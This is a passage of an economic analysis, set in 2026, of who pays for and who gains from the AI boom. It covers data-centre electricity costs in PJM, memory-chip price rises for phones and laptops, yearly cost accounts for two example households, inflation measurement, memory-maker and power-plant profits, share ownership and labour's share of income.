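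IDC advises people who need a phone or laptop to buy in the 2026 holiday season rather than wait for prices to fall. It sells research to device makers, which benefit when customers buy sooner, but the advice follows from its forecast that average phone prices will peak only in the second quarter of 2028. Relief may come earlier for cheap phones. TrendForce said on 3 December that prices of storage and LPDDR4X, an older type of phone DRAM, could start to fall sooner than expected in 2027, partly because phone makers are cutting production. Counterpoint, however, expects phone DRAM prices in general to jump again in the first quarter.

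Any recovery in 2028 looks small. IDC expects phone shipments to grow by 3.1% and PC shipments by 4.0%, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The average phone would then cost $685, no less than in 2027.

### Why Apple and Samsung have done better

Apple and Samsung were the only two of the five largest phone makers to grow in the second quarter of 2026, IDC found.

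| Maker | Change in shipments, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | +8.1% |
| Apple | +14.9% |
| Xiaomi | −26.4% |
| OPPO | −17.1% |
| vivo | −19.6% |
| All others | −13.1% |

IDC reported in December 2025 that both had long-term agreements covering supplies up to 24 months ahead. A maker with such an agreement can keep its factories running while others wait for chips, and may also pay less, depending on how the contract sets the price. Samsung also has the advantage of making its own memory.

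Memory is also a smaller share of what their phones cost. Suppose an Android phone sells for $500 and an iPhone for $800, and the $60 of memory in each triples in price. If the Android maker passes on the $120 increase and Apple absorbs it, the gap between the phones shrinks from $300 to $180. IDC says more consumers choose a premium brand when the gap narrows, especially where they can pay in interest-free instalments. Spread over two years, a $120 increase adds $5 a month.

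Size alone doesn't explain how phone makers' shipments changed. Shipments from Xiaomi, the third-largest, fell by a larger percentage than those of the smaller brands as a group. Xiaomi depends heavily on cheap phones, and it deliberately sold fewer of them to protect its profits. Huawei, which isn't in the top five, grew by 19.9%. It kept its prices steady in China while its Android competitors raised theirs, and Counterpoint also credits its access to Chinese-made components.

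Results among PC makers are also mixed. IDC thinks the largest are best placed because of their buying power and long relationships with suppliers. In the second quarter, Lenovo's market share rose from 23.7% to 24.4%, although it shipped slightly fewer machines than a year earlier. But HP, the second largest, shipped 9% fewer, nearly twice the market's overall decline, while Apple shipped 10.1% more, ICT Business reports.

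The leaders' advantage may shrink. Their agreements will expire, and the new ones will reflect higher prices. Some of Apple's strong spring sales also came from people who bought early to avoid a price increase and won't need another phone for years. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall in 2027 by 4% for Apple, 3% for Samsung and 6% for the market.

IDC expects some smaller makers of cheap phones to close or leave the market, and Counterpoint expects others to withdraw from the countries where they earn least. IDC forecasts that phone shipments in 2027 will fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 4.5% in Western Europe, where premium phones and instalment plans are more common. If the brands that served the poorer markets disappear, fewer companies will compete for those customers when memory becomes cheaper.

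## How large is the cost for a household, and who feels it most?

The two example American households in this section pay about $90 to $340 more a year because of data centres and the memory shortage. The poorer household pays less in dollars, but the cost is about ten times as large a share of its income. Families in poor countries who depend on a cheap phone may lose more than either household.

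### What households spend on electricity and devices

Electricity made up 2.5% of spending by urban Americans in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Phones, computers and their accessories made up 0.75%. A 1% rise in electricity prices therefore costs the average household about as much as a 3.3% rise in device prices.

Poorer households spend a much larger share of their income on electricity. The table uses 2023 data from the government's household survey, published as *Expenditures* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

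| Household income | Spending on electricity, 2023 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | $1,191 | At least 7.9% |
| $70,000–99,999 | $1,789 | 1.8–2.6% |
| $100,000–149,999 | $1,897 | 1.3–1.9% |

Households in the bottom row have at least six times the income of those in the top row but spend only 1.6 times as much on electricity.

People can cut their spending on devices more easily than on electricity, by buying a cheaper model or keeping the old one for longer. The average household spent about $69,500 on goods and services in 2025, excluding pension contributions, insurance and donations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). If devices made up 0.75% of that, they would cost about $520. The poorest fifth of households spent $37,935 in total, so the same share would be about $285, or 1.6% of their average income of $18,125. Electricity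 is the larger expense for them.

These households spend twice their income partly because the group includes students, retired people living on savings and people whose income is temporarily low. Measuring costs as a share of income therefore exaggerates the burden on some of them, so also measuring them as a share of spending is a useful check.

### A yearly account for two households

One example household has the average income of the poorest fifth and lives in New Jersey, where default supply contracts pass PJM's capacity prices on to customers. The other has the average income of the richest fifth and lives in a state with regulated rates.

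| Assumption | New Jersey household | Household in a regulated state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $18,125 | $286,188 |
| Electricity use | 650 kWh a month, 1.5 kilowatts at the peak | 1,200 kWh a month |
| Phones | Two at $200, replaced every four years | Three at $1,000, replaced every four years |
| Laptops | One at $500, replaced every six years | Two at $1,200, replaced every five years |

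PJM's market monitor attributes about 45% of capacity charges for 2026/27 to data centres, which comes to $81 a year for the New Jersey household. The high case uses the full $81 and adds $5 per MWh for energy, the effect estimated with the Dallas Fed's model around Virginia and the Carolinas. The low case halves the $81, because more old plants might have closed without data centres, and adds only $0.50 per MWh.

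For the household in the regulated state, the electricity rate stays the same in the low case and rises 3% from 15 cents per kWh in the high case.

The phone cases use the earlier example, in which memory costs three or 4.5 times as much as before and makers pass on the whole increase. The $200 phones rise in price by 25% or 44%, and the $1,000 phones by 12% or 21%. The assumed increases for laptops are 20% or 60% for the cheap one and 10% or 25% for the better ones.

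| Extra cost per year | New Jersey household, low–high | Household in a regulated state, low–high |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $44–120 | $0–65 |
| Phones and laptops | $42–94 | $138–278 |
| Total | $86–214 | $138–343 |
| Share of income | 0.5–1.2% | 0.05–0.12% |
| Share of spending | 0.2–0.6% | 0.1–0.2% |

The poorer household spends more on electricity than on devices, but the extra cost of each is about the same because device prices have risen by a much larger percentage. In the regulated state, the same household's extra electricity cost would be at most $35 a year, and devices would make up most of its total extra cost. Most poor Americans outside PJM are probably in that position.

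Income matters more than location. If the richer household moved to New Jersey, its total cost would rise to $218–496, still less than 0.2% of its income.

The yearly figures also don't show when the cost arrives. If the poorer household's laptop breaks during the shortage, in the high case the household has to find an extra $300 at once, equal to six days' income, or go without a laptop.

The account includes some costs that AI didn't cause. Its electricity figures cover data centres of every kind, and its device figures attribute the whole rise in memory prices to AI, although the memory market's usual cycle and stockpiling contributed. But it leaves out new transmission lines and whatever shops and other businesses add to their prices to cover their own higher costs.

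A report cited by Goldman Sachs estimated that data centres added about €360 to a typical Irish household's energy bills between 2015 and 2023 (杨, 2026, *AI加剧美国通胀*). That is about €45 a year, close to the low case for New Jersey.

Other price rises have cost American households more. The average household spent $2,503 on petrol in 2025. Petrol was 37% more expensive in October 2026 than a year earlier, so buying the same amount would cost roughly $900 more a year.

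### Renters and homes with electric heating

Tenants who pay their own electricity bills have fewer ways to reduce them than homeowners do. The landlord usually chooses the heating, fridge and insulation but saves nothing if the home uses less power. Tenants in flats can rarely install solar panels. If the rent includes electricity, the landlord bears any price increase until the lease is up for renewal, and may then raise the rent. For most tenants, rent is the bigger problem. Average household spending on rented homes rose by $612 in 2025, even with homeowners included in the average.

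Electric heating can double the effect of data centres on a bill. If the New Jersey household heats its home with simple electric radiators that use 7,500 kWh each winter, data centres add about $87–236 a year to its electricity cost instead of $44–120. In the high case, its total reaches 1.8% of income. Most households pay for capacity through a price per kWh, so they pay a share of the capacity cost on the electricity used for heating too. If the household's supplier charged for capacity according to demand on summer afternoons, heating would add only the energy part, at most about $38.

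Some states cap poor customers' energy bills at a percentage of their income. Households in these schemes are largely protected from price increases, and other customers or taxpayers cover the rest of the bill.

### Where a phone is the only computer

American data centres have little direct effect on electricity bills in poor countries. Higher memory prices matter more there, because a cheap phone is many people's only way to get online.

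If a family that lives on $1,500 a year used to buy an $80 phone and the cheapest one now costs $130, the extra $50 is 3.3% of its yearly income. That is twice the share that the poorer American household loses when it has to replace its laptop. Spread over four years, the $50 is 0.8% of the family's income each year, for one phone.

Many such families won't pay it. Some will share an old phone, and others will choose a basic phone with buttons, which can make calls and, in many countries, send money through text menus. People with basic phones lose internet access, including online lessons, job advertisements and video calls with relatives abroad. Price indexes don't measure that loss, because these people have stopped buying the product.

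### What the official inflation figures show

US consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, or 2.6% excluding food and energy, according to PBS News' *Inflation worsened last month to 3.7% as midterm elections near* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not calculate a yearly rate for October because a government shutdown had stopped it collecting prices in October 2025. Its monthly figures still show how much each item has recently contributed to inflation. Each contribution in the table is the item's price change multiplied by its share of spending.

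| Item | Share of spending | Price change, July to October 2026 | Contribution to inflation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 4.1% | +14.5% | 0.6 |
| Electricity | 2.5% | +0.9% | 0.02 |
| Computers and related equipment | 0.3% | +5.8% | 0.02 |
| Phones and related equipment | 0.4% | −1.3% | −0.01 |
| All items | 100% | +1.4% | 1.4 |

Computers added as much to inflation as electricity did, although people spend about eight times as much on electricity. The 5.8% rise in computer prices is equivalent to 25% a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). The official computer index was still 1% lower in January 2026 than in September 2025, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*, although memory prices had already jumped. Shops were probably still selling machines built with cheaper chips.

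Phone prices fell in the official index while IDC's average phone price rose sharply, partly because the index tries to compare like with like. The loss of cheap models therefore doesn't by itself raise it. Americans also buy a lot of iPhones, and memory was a smaller part of their cost.

### How the index treats a laptop with less memory

Statisticians try to measure how much more people pay for the same thing, so when a shop replaces one laptop with another, they estimate what the difference in specification is worth and remove it from the price comparison. They can base the estimate on the price of the part that changed, or on a statistical model of how laptop prices vary with memory, screen size and other features.

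Suppose a $700 laptop with 16 GB of memory gives way to one with 8 GB at the same price. The buyer pays no more than before, but the index should rise, because $700 now buys less. How far it rises depends on the value of the missing 8 GB:

price change = new price ÷ (old price − value of the missing memory) − 1

If statisticians used the October 2025 contract price of about $35 for 8 GB of memory, the index would rise by 5%. If they used the September 2026 price of about $192, it would rise by 38%. Both figures overstate the loss for someone who only sends emails and never needed 16 GB.

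The same method can understate the harm to people who buy the cheapest models. If a $180 phone disappears and the cheapest one left costs $230 and has a better camera, statisticians may attribute $40 of the difference to the camera. The index then shows a rise of about 5%, while a buyer who didn't want the better camera has to pay 28% more.

### How much of inflation is due to AI?

Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026 that the AI boom was adding about 0.45 percentage points to US core inflation, as reported in 金十数据's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026). Core inflation here means the rise in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, without food and energy. Software and accessories account for about 0.20 points, computers and other electronics for 0.15, electricity for 0.05–0.10 and industrial metals for 0.05. Core inflation excludes household electricity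 bills, so the electricity contribution must come through businesses' costs.

Goldman thinks most of the software part is a measurement bias. Software and accessories have a weight of only 0.03% in the consumer price index. But in July, Goldman expected a 30% rise in their prices to add 0.36 points to core PCE inflation, which implies a weight of about 1.2%, forty times as large. The price series closely follows the cost of memory, so the PCE index probably counts a rise in the price of memory modules as a rise in software prices too.

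The effect was large enough to distort the headline figures. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) found that software's contribution to inflation in the four months to March 2026 was more than nine standard deviations above its average since 2000. PIMCO's *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories* found that PCE inflation, which normally runs 0.3–0.4 points below consumer price inflation, was 0.6 points above it in early 2026.

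Without software, Goldman's estimate falls to about 0.25 points. Based on the weights in the consumer price index, AI would have added a similar amount, about 0.26 points, if it had raised the price of every phone and computer by 25% and the price of electricity by 3%. For the average household, 0.25% of spending on goods and services is about $174 a year, which is within the range of the household account.

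A Minneapolis Fed study found a larger effect, with demand for AI hardware adding about 0.4 points to inflation and tariffs adding 0.2–0.4, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). Prices of video and computer equipment fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, but by July 2026 they were up 12.2%. Part of the cost to households is therefore a price cut they never got. If a $500 laptop would have fallen to $468 but costs $600 instead, the buyer has lost $132 rather than $100. The household account leaves out this part of the cost because it compares prices only with those before the shortage.

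Goldman expected a much smaller effect in other rich countries, with more expensive memory adding only 0.01–0.09 points to inflation at its peak in the euro area, Britain, Canada and similar economies. This is mainly because their price indexes give the affected products less weight. People there pay much the same for a laptop, so the gap reflects differences in the indexes more than differences in household costs.

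Electricity could matter more later. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that data centres would add 0.04–0.13 percentage points to inflation in 2030. Goldman expects AI's total contribution to core inflation to fall to 0.10 percentage points by the end of 2027. AI would then be raising prices only slightly, but households would still be paying the higher prices caused by earlier increases.

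Inflation can also cost households money by leading to higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, mainly because of inflation caused more by petrol than by chips. Preston Caldwell of the research firm Morningstar thinks continued AI demand could lead to several more increases in 2027. Each quarter-point rise costs a household with $5,000 of variable-rate card debt about $12.50 a year, although higher rates do not increase the supply of memory chips.

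## Who receives the extra money paid for power and chips?

Most of the extra money goes to companies that already owned power plants or memory factories when demand jumped. Memory makers receive far more than power companies. The three largest together earned about $170 billion more operating profit in their latest quarter than a year earlier, while PJM's capacity charges rose by about $14 billion for a whole year. AI companies paid most of that $170 billion, but buyers of phones, computers and other devices probably paid between a fifth and two-fifths of it.

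### Owners of existing power plants

PJM's capacity auction pays nearly every plant the same price, however little the plant needs to stay open. Suppose a 1,000 MW plant needs $9 million a year from the auction, on top of its energy sales, to cover its costs. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, it receives $10.6 million, which leaves a surplus of $1.6 million. At the 2026/27 price of $329.17, it receives $120 million, which leaves $111 million. The owner spends nothing extra and the plant produces no more, so the whole increase is scarcity rent.

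Talen Energy, which owns power plants in Pennsylvania and elsewhere, sold 6,702 MW for about $805 million in the 2026/27 auction (Talen Energy, 2025). At the region-wide price for 2024/25, the same megawatts would have earned about $71 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because in 2024/25 some zones paid more than the region-wide price and PJM gave gas and coal plants higher ratings that year.

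Data centres account for about half of Talen's gain. The market monitor's rerun of the auction without data centres implies a price of about $180. At that price, Talen would have received $440 million, $365 million less than it did.

Talen's capacity income will rise to $1.07 billion in 2027/28 and $1.21 billion in 2028/29, according to Talen Energy (2025) and Talen Energy (2026). The capacity price barely changes over these years, so the growth comes from selling more megawatts. Most of those megawatts cannot be new to the grid, because Talen sold 1,435 MW more for 2028/29 than for the year before, while PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades across the region.

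S&P Global (2025) reports that Constellation Energy sold over 18,000 MW of mostly nuclear capacity in the 2026/27 auction. That capacity is worth at least $2.2 billion, about $2 billion more than it would have been at the 2024/25 price.

Higher energy prices add to these gains. In the Dallas Fed's model, data centres add $5 per MWh to energy prices around Virginia and the Carolinas. With that increase, a 1,000 MW nuclear plant that runs 90% of the time would earn an extra $39 million a year, unless its owner had already sold the power at a fixed price.

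### Regulated utilities

A regulated utility earns its profit on what it builds. Its state commission lets it charge customers each year for:

running costs + depreciation + allowed return × investment not yet recovered

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and lines that will last 40 years. Shareholders put up half the money, on which the commission allows them a 10% return, and lenders provide the other half at 5% interest. In the first year, customers pay $2.5 million of depreciation, $2.5 million of interest and $5 million of profit for the shareholders, plus running costs and taxes. The profit shrinks as customers pay off the investment, but it adds up to about $100 million over the 40 years.

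Part of this profit is needed to attract investors, who would put their savings elsewhere if they earned nothing. If they would have accepted an 8% return, only the other two percentage points, worth $1 million in the first year, are pure gain.

A utility that passes on the cost of power without markup, as PPL does, profits from a new substation but not from a higher capacity price. A data centre can therefore raise bills through the power market without benefiting the local utility's shareholders. Talen and Constellation, which own power plants, gain from higher capacity prices even if nothing new is built.

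### The memory makers

The table gives the latest results for Samsung's chip division, SK hynix and Micron. Micron's quarter runs from June to August, and the other two companies' quarters run from July to September. The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Samsung's Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026), Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) and 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). The 2025 figures come from The Tech Outlook's *Samsung Electronics announces Q3 2025 results*, DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results* and 박's article.

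| Company | Revenue, 2026 | Operating profit, 2026 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung chip division | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won (72%) | 33.1 trillion won | 7.0 trillion won (21%) |
| SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won (80%) | 24.4 trillion won | 11.4 trillion won (47%) |
| Micron | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion (81%) | $11.3 billion | $3.7 billion (32%) |

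The percentages are operating margins, the share of revenue left after all costs except interest and tax. The three businesses' combined operating profit rose by about $170 billion, at about 1,330 won to the dollar. Samsung's chip division also makes processors, but memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of its revenue, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026).

Higher prices explain most of the growth in Samsung's memory revenue. Its average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Memory revenue for those months was 336 trillion won, compared with 78 trillion for nine months at the 2025 rate. At 2025 prices, the 2026 sales would have brought in about 91 trillion, so Samsung sold only about 16% more memory.

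Net profit is less useful for comparing these quarters. SK hynix's net profit was 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* puts it 58% below the previous quarter's, which included unusual gains outside the main business, according to Ansari and Kyal (2026) in *SK Hynix postQ*. Tax would normally take about a quarter of operating profit, so SK hynix probably also lost money on investments or currencies in the third quarter.

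### How much of it did ordinary buyers pay?

When a cloud company pays more for memory, the extra money moves from its shareholders to the memory maker's shareholders. Consumers bear that cost only if the cloud company raises its prices or they own shares in it. When a phone maker pays more, the buyer of the phone usually covers most of the increase. Micron's results by business unit, with margins from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, give a rough idea of how its profit splits between these two kinds of customer.

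| Micron unit | Revenue | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core data centre | $18.0 billion | 85% | 25% |
| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | 76% | 48% |
| Mobile and client (phones and PCs) | $13.1 billion | 88% | 29% |
| Automotive and embedded | $6.8 billion | 79% | 20% |

Micron's phone and PC unit had the company's highest operating margin and was the only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. It made $88 of operating profit on every $100 of sales, compared with $76 for cloud memory. Large cloud companies have contracts that limit price rises, and HBM costs more to make per bit, so phone and PC makers were paying further above cost than the companies behind the shortage.

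Micron's two units that sell to makers of phones, PCs, cars and other devices earned about $17 billion of operating profit, up from no more than $1.5 billion a year earlier. That increase of at least $15 billion is nearly 40% of the company's total. If the share were the same at all three memory makers, device makers would have paid about $65 billion of the $170 billion. The Korean companies probably depend less on device makers, because they make more HBM.

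An estimate from the number of devices gives a lower figure. IDC's forecast for 2026 averages about 270 million phones and 64 million PCs a quarter. If each phone has 8 GB of DRAM, each PC has 16 GB, and DRAM costs $1.90 per gigabit instead of 42 cents, the extra cost is about $38 billion a quarter, a little over a fifth of the $170 billion. This estimate leaves out storage chips, cars, televisions and consoles, so the true figure is probably between the two.

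Households don't pay all of this either. Businesses buy many of the laptops, and device makers have absorbed part of the increase. Samsung's device division lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, including 0.6 trillion in phones and network equipment. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*, attributes the loss to memory prices, along with raw material and shipping costs. Samsung's shareholders were more than compensated, because the chip division earned more than 100 times what the device division lost.

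Some of the data-centre money comes from ordinary organisations such as hospitals, banks and universities, which also pay more for the memory in their servers. The Micron figures don't separate these buyers from AI companies.

AI companies will probably pay a larger share in 2027. Micron has agreed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM and expects sharply higher HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability with ordinary DRAM.

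In the power market, customers other than data centres pay about nine-tenths of PJM's capacity charges, so a dollar of extra profit at Talen is much more likely to come from a household than a dollar at Micron is.

### Nvidia's profits come from other companies

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its revenue doubled in a year.

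Data centres supplied about 93% of that revenue, and everything else, including graphics cards for games, supplied about $8 billion. Nvidia's profit is therefore mostly a transfer from the shareholders of AI and cloud companies to its own. A household that never uses AI pays very little of it. Some of Nvidia's revenue goes to memory makers for the HBM in its processors, so adding its revenue to theirs would count that money twice.

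### Shareholders, governments and employees

SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, with at least 30 trillion in dividends and more than 60 trillion in share buybacks. It will cancel the shares it buys, so each remaining share will have a larger claim on future profits. The total is about 58% of the company's net profit for the first nine months, which was 173.7 trillion won (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*), and will be a smaller share of full-year profit.

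Samsung expects to return 90–110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. It has declared a dividend of 30 trillion won for the third quarter, but its board won't decide how to return most of the rest until late January.

Governments take a large share through company tax. South Korea raised its top rate to 25% for 2026, or 27.5% including local tax. Samsung's third-quarter net income was 75.1 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). That is 30% less than its operating profit, and tax probably explains most of the difference. Micron's net profit was 14% less than its operating profit, which suggests it pays a much lower rate.

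At a 27.5% tax rate, the two Korean companies would owe about 52 trillion won, or $39 billion, on one quarter's operating profit. They will pay less because South Korea gives large chipmakers a tax credit of up to 20% of their investment in domestic chip factories. Memory buyers are spread around the world, so the shortage also moves tax revenue between countries. Someone who buys a phone in Kenya helps fund South Korea's government, while Kenya's government collects only a little more sales tax.

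SK hynix employees receive 10% of the company's yearly operating profit as bonuses, with no upper limit, under a 2025 agreement with its unions. The company pays a fifth of the money over the following two years. Ten percent of the third quarter's operating profit is 8.3 trillion won, an average of about $180,000 for each of roughly 35,000 employees for those three months, though individual bonuses depend on salary.

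The gap between Samsung's chip and device divisions has led to an internal dispute over bonuses, according to *삼성 반도체 초호황의 역설···실적은 웃고 조직은 울었다* (신, 2026). High memory prices enrich the chip division but raise the cost of the device division's phones, so the shortage can benefit workers in one division and hurt those in the other.

### Do high profits pay for new supply?

The sellers' best argument for their high profits is that the money pays for the factories that will end the shortage. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said with the company's latest results that it was increasing its investment in manufacturing. Memory makers need more factories, since Samsung's memory lines ran at 100% of their available time in the first nine months of 2026.

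Investment is rising. Samsung spent 29 trillion won on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, about twice the 14.1 trillion it spent in the second. It expects to spend 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion on its chip division. SK hynix plans to bring its new M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to increase investment sharply in 2027.

But the makers are earning far more than they invest. Samsung's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 56.9 trillion won, 22% of its 254 trillion won operating profit. Its second-quarter spending was 31.5% below analysts' expectations, and it had 91 trillion won of cash left over, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron invested $7.8 billion in the quarter to May, slightly more than analysts expected but less than a third of the $25.4 billion its operations brought in (S&P Global, 2026). For the full year, Samsung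 expects to return more to shareholders than it invests.

When SK hynix announced its M15X factory in 2024, it put the total cost at more than 20 trillion won. The company now makes about four times that in operating profit in a single quarter. It was already building the factory in 2025, when its operating margin was 47%, so it didn't need an 80% margin to afford it.

The makers have a better argument about risk. They decide whether to build by guessing what memory will cost in three or four years, and they cut investment after losing money in 2023. SK hynix now has 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt, so it could keep building through the next slump, which would benefit buyers. But the makers could also use the cash to buy back shares.

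A new chip factory takes a long time to build and start up, however much a company spends. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, and Micron expects supply to tighten in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). If these forecasts are right, buyers will keep paying shortage prices for several more years before they benefit from today's investment.

The argument that high prices encourage new supply is weaker for power plants, since high capacity prices have attracted very little new construction in PJM, though they may have kept some old plants open. Regulated utilities increase their profits by building, whereas memory makers have an incentive to hold back. Utility customers therefore have more reason to worry about too much investment, and phone and computer buyers about too little.

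## Do people who own little capital share in the gains?

As critics of the AI boom often argue, its profits go mostly to people who own capital, and the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares. Consumers also pay for the boom through higher prices. But most American adults now use AI services, often for free, and surveys suggest that these are worth more to users in total than the higher prices cost. The benefit is very uneven. Half of users value it at less than about $140 a year, and people who don't use AI pay the higher prices and get little in return.

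### Who owns the shares

The poorer half of American households by wealth held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The table gives the value of each group's holdings in the third quarter of 2025.

| Households by wealth | Value of shares and funds | Part of the total | Average per household |
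|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $28.3 trillion | About half | $21 million |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | Over a third | $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | About $7 trillion | About an eighth | $130,000 |
| Poorest 50% | About $0.6 trillion | 1.1% | $9,000 |

The dollar figures for the first two groups come from the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and its matching series for the next 9%. The other two are estimates. CBS News reports that the richest 1% held about $55 trillion of wealth of all kinds, or 31.7% of the total, so total household wealth was about $173 trillion. About 33% of household wealth was in shares at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). That makes about $57 trillion of shares, and the poorest half's 1.1% of them is about $0.6 trillion.

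The holdings of the richest 1% grew by $5 trillion between the first and third quarters of 2025, about eight times the value of all the shares the poorer half owned. Some of the growth came from new purchases, and AI was not the only reason share prices rose.

We can use these figures to test the critics' claim about capacity charges. Suppose higher charges move $100 from American households to American shareholders. As noted earlier, households earning $100,000–149,999 spend about 1.6 times as much on electricity as those earning under $15,000. Even if the bills of the richer and poorer halves differed by that much, the poorer half would still pay about $39 of the $100. It would get back $1.10 through its shares, while the richest 1% would get about $50. This calculation assumes that households with low incomes also have little wealth, and it ignores company tax and pensions, but correcting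 for these would not close the gap.

Pensions do spread the gains further. Defined-contribution plans include 401(k) accounts, so a worker with even a modest account gains when AI companies' shares held in it go up. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately from the shares in the table. Its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* puts the portion of defined-contribution money held by households in the richest 1%, excluding the top 0.1%, at 10.6% in early 2026.

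Defined-benefit pensions, in which an employer promises a fixed income, are spread even more evenly. The same 0.9% of households held 5.0% of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*, and the Federal Reserve puts the top 0.1%'s share at 1.6%. But a retiree's fixed pension doesn't grow when shares rise. The gain goes to the taxpayers or company responsible for the pension, because it becomes cheaper to fund.

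Anyone who starts saving now also gains less than people who already own shares, because today's share prices include the profits investors expect from AI.

### How much of the fall in labour's share is due to AI?

People with few shares live mainly on their wages, so the split of national income between pay and profit matters to them. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that if the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

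A second official measure was also at a record low, 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It is higher than the first because it covers only businesses and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay.

The fall in labor's share of income began much too early for AI to have started it. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that the second measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001. It fell in the 2000s, steadied in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic.

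Economists at the New York Fed found in *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that labour's share had dropped 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, following much the same path as in the recoveries before 2000. They also found that all of the fall between 2019 and 2024 came from lower pay shares within industries, and none from the growth of industries that pay out little of their income in wages.

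That makes it less likely that AI has lowered labour's share by expanding industries, such as cloud computing, that employ few people for their size. It doesn't rule this out, because the study uses only 14 broad sectors, so a shift from one kind of manufacturing to another would look like a change within a sector. The data also end in 2024, before most of the boom.

Other causes explain a good part of the longer decline in the labor share. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, reports an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick. They attribute about a third of the decline to business owners changing their companies' legal form to save tax. A doctor who owns her practice may now take as profit what she used to take as salary for the same work.

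Bernstein also gives a simple formula for the change:

change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If hourly pay rises by 4%, prices by 3% and output per hour by 2%, labour's share of income falls by 1%, from 50% to about 49.5%. The share falls whenever prices and productivity together rise faster than pay. In 2026, the inflation that followed the war in the Middle East helped lower it. AI might also have contributed by raising productivity, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

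AI infrastructure can lower labour's share of national income without replacing any workers, by making chip companies more profitable. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion. If it had about doubled in a year, as revenue did, the increase would be about $33 billion, or 0.4% of a national income of roughly $8 trillion a quarter. Adding that much profit to national income would lower labour's share by about 0.2 percentage points. This is a rough upper estimate for one company, since Nvidia earns part of its profit abroad, but it suggests that the boom could explain a noticeable part of the latest fall in labour's share.

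The evidence that AI has lowered pay by replacing workers is weaker. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) found little sign of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that young people were finding it harder to enter certain occupations. One study reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The researchers think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

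A smaller labour share also doesn't have to mean lower pay. If national income grows from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 50% to 45%, workers' income rises from 50 to 54. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that automation can raise average wages while widening inequality. So far, workers have gained very little. Bernstein quotes figures from the journalist Greg Ip showing that, after inflation, hourly wages have risen by 3% since the end of 2019 and profits by 50%.

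### What AI services are worth to their users

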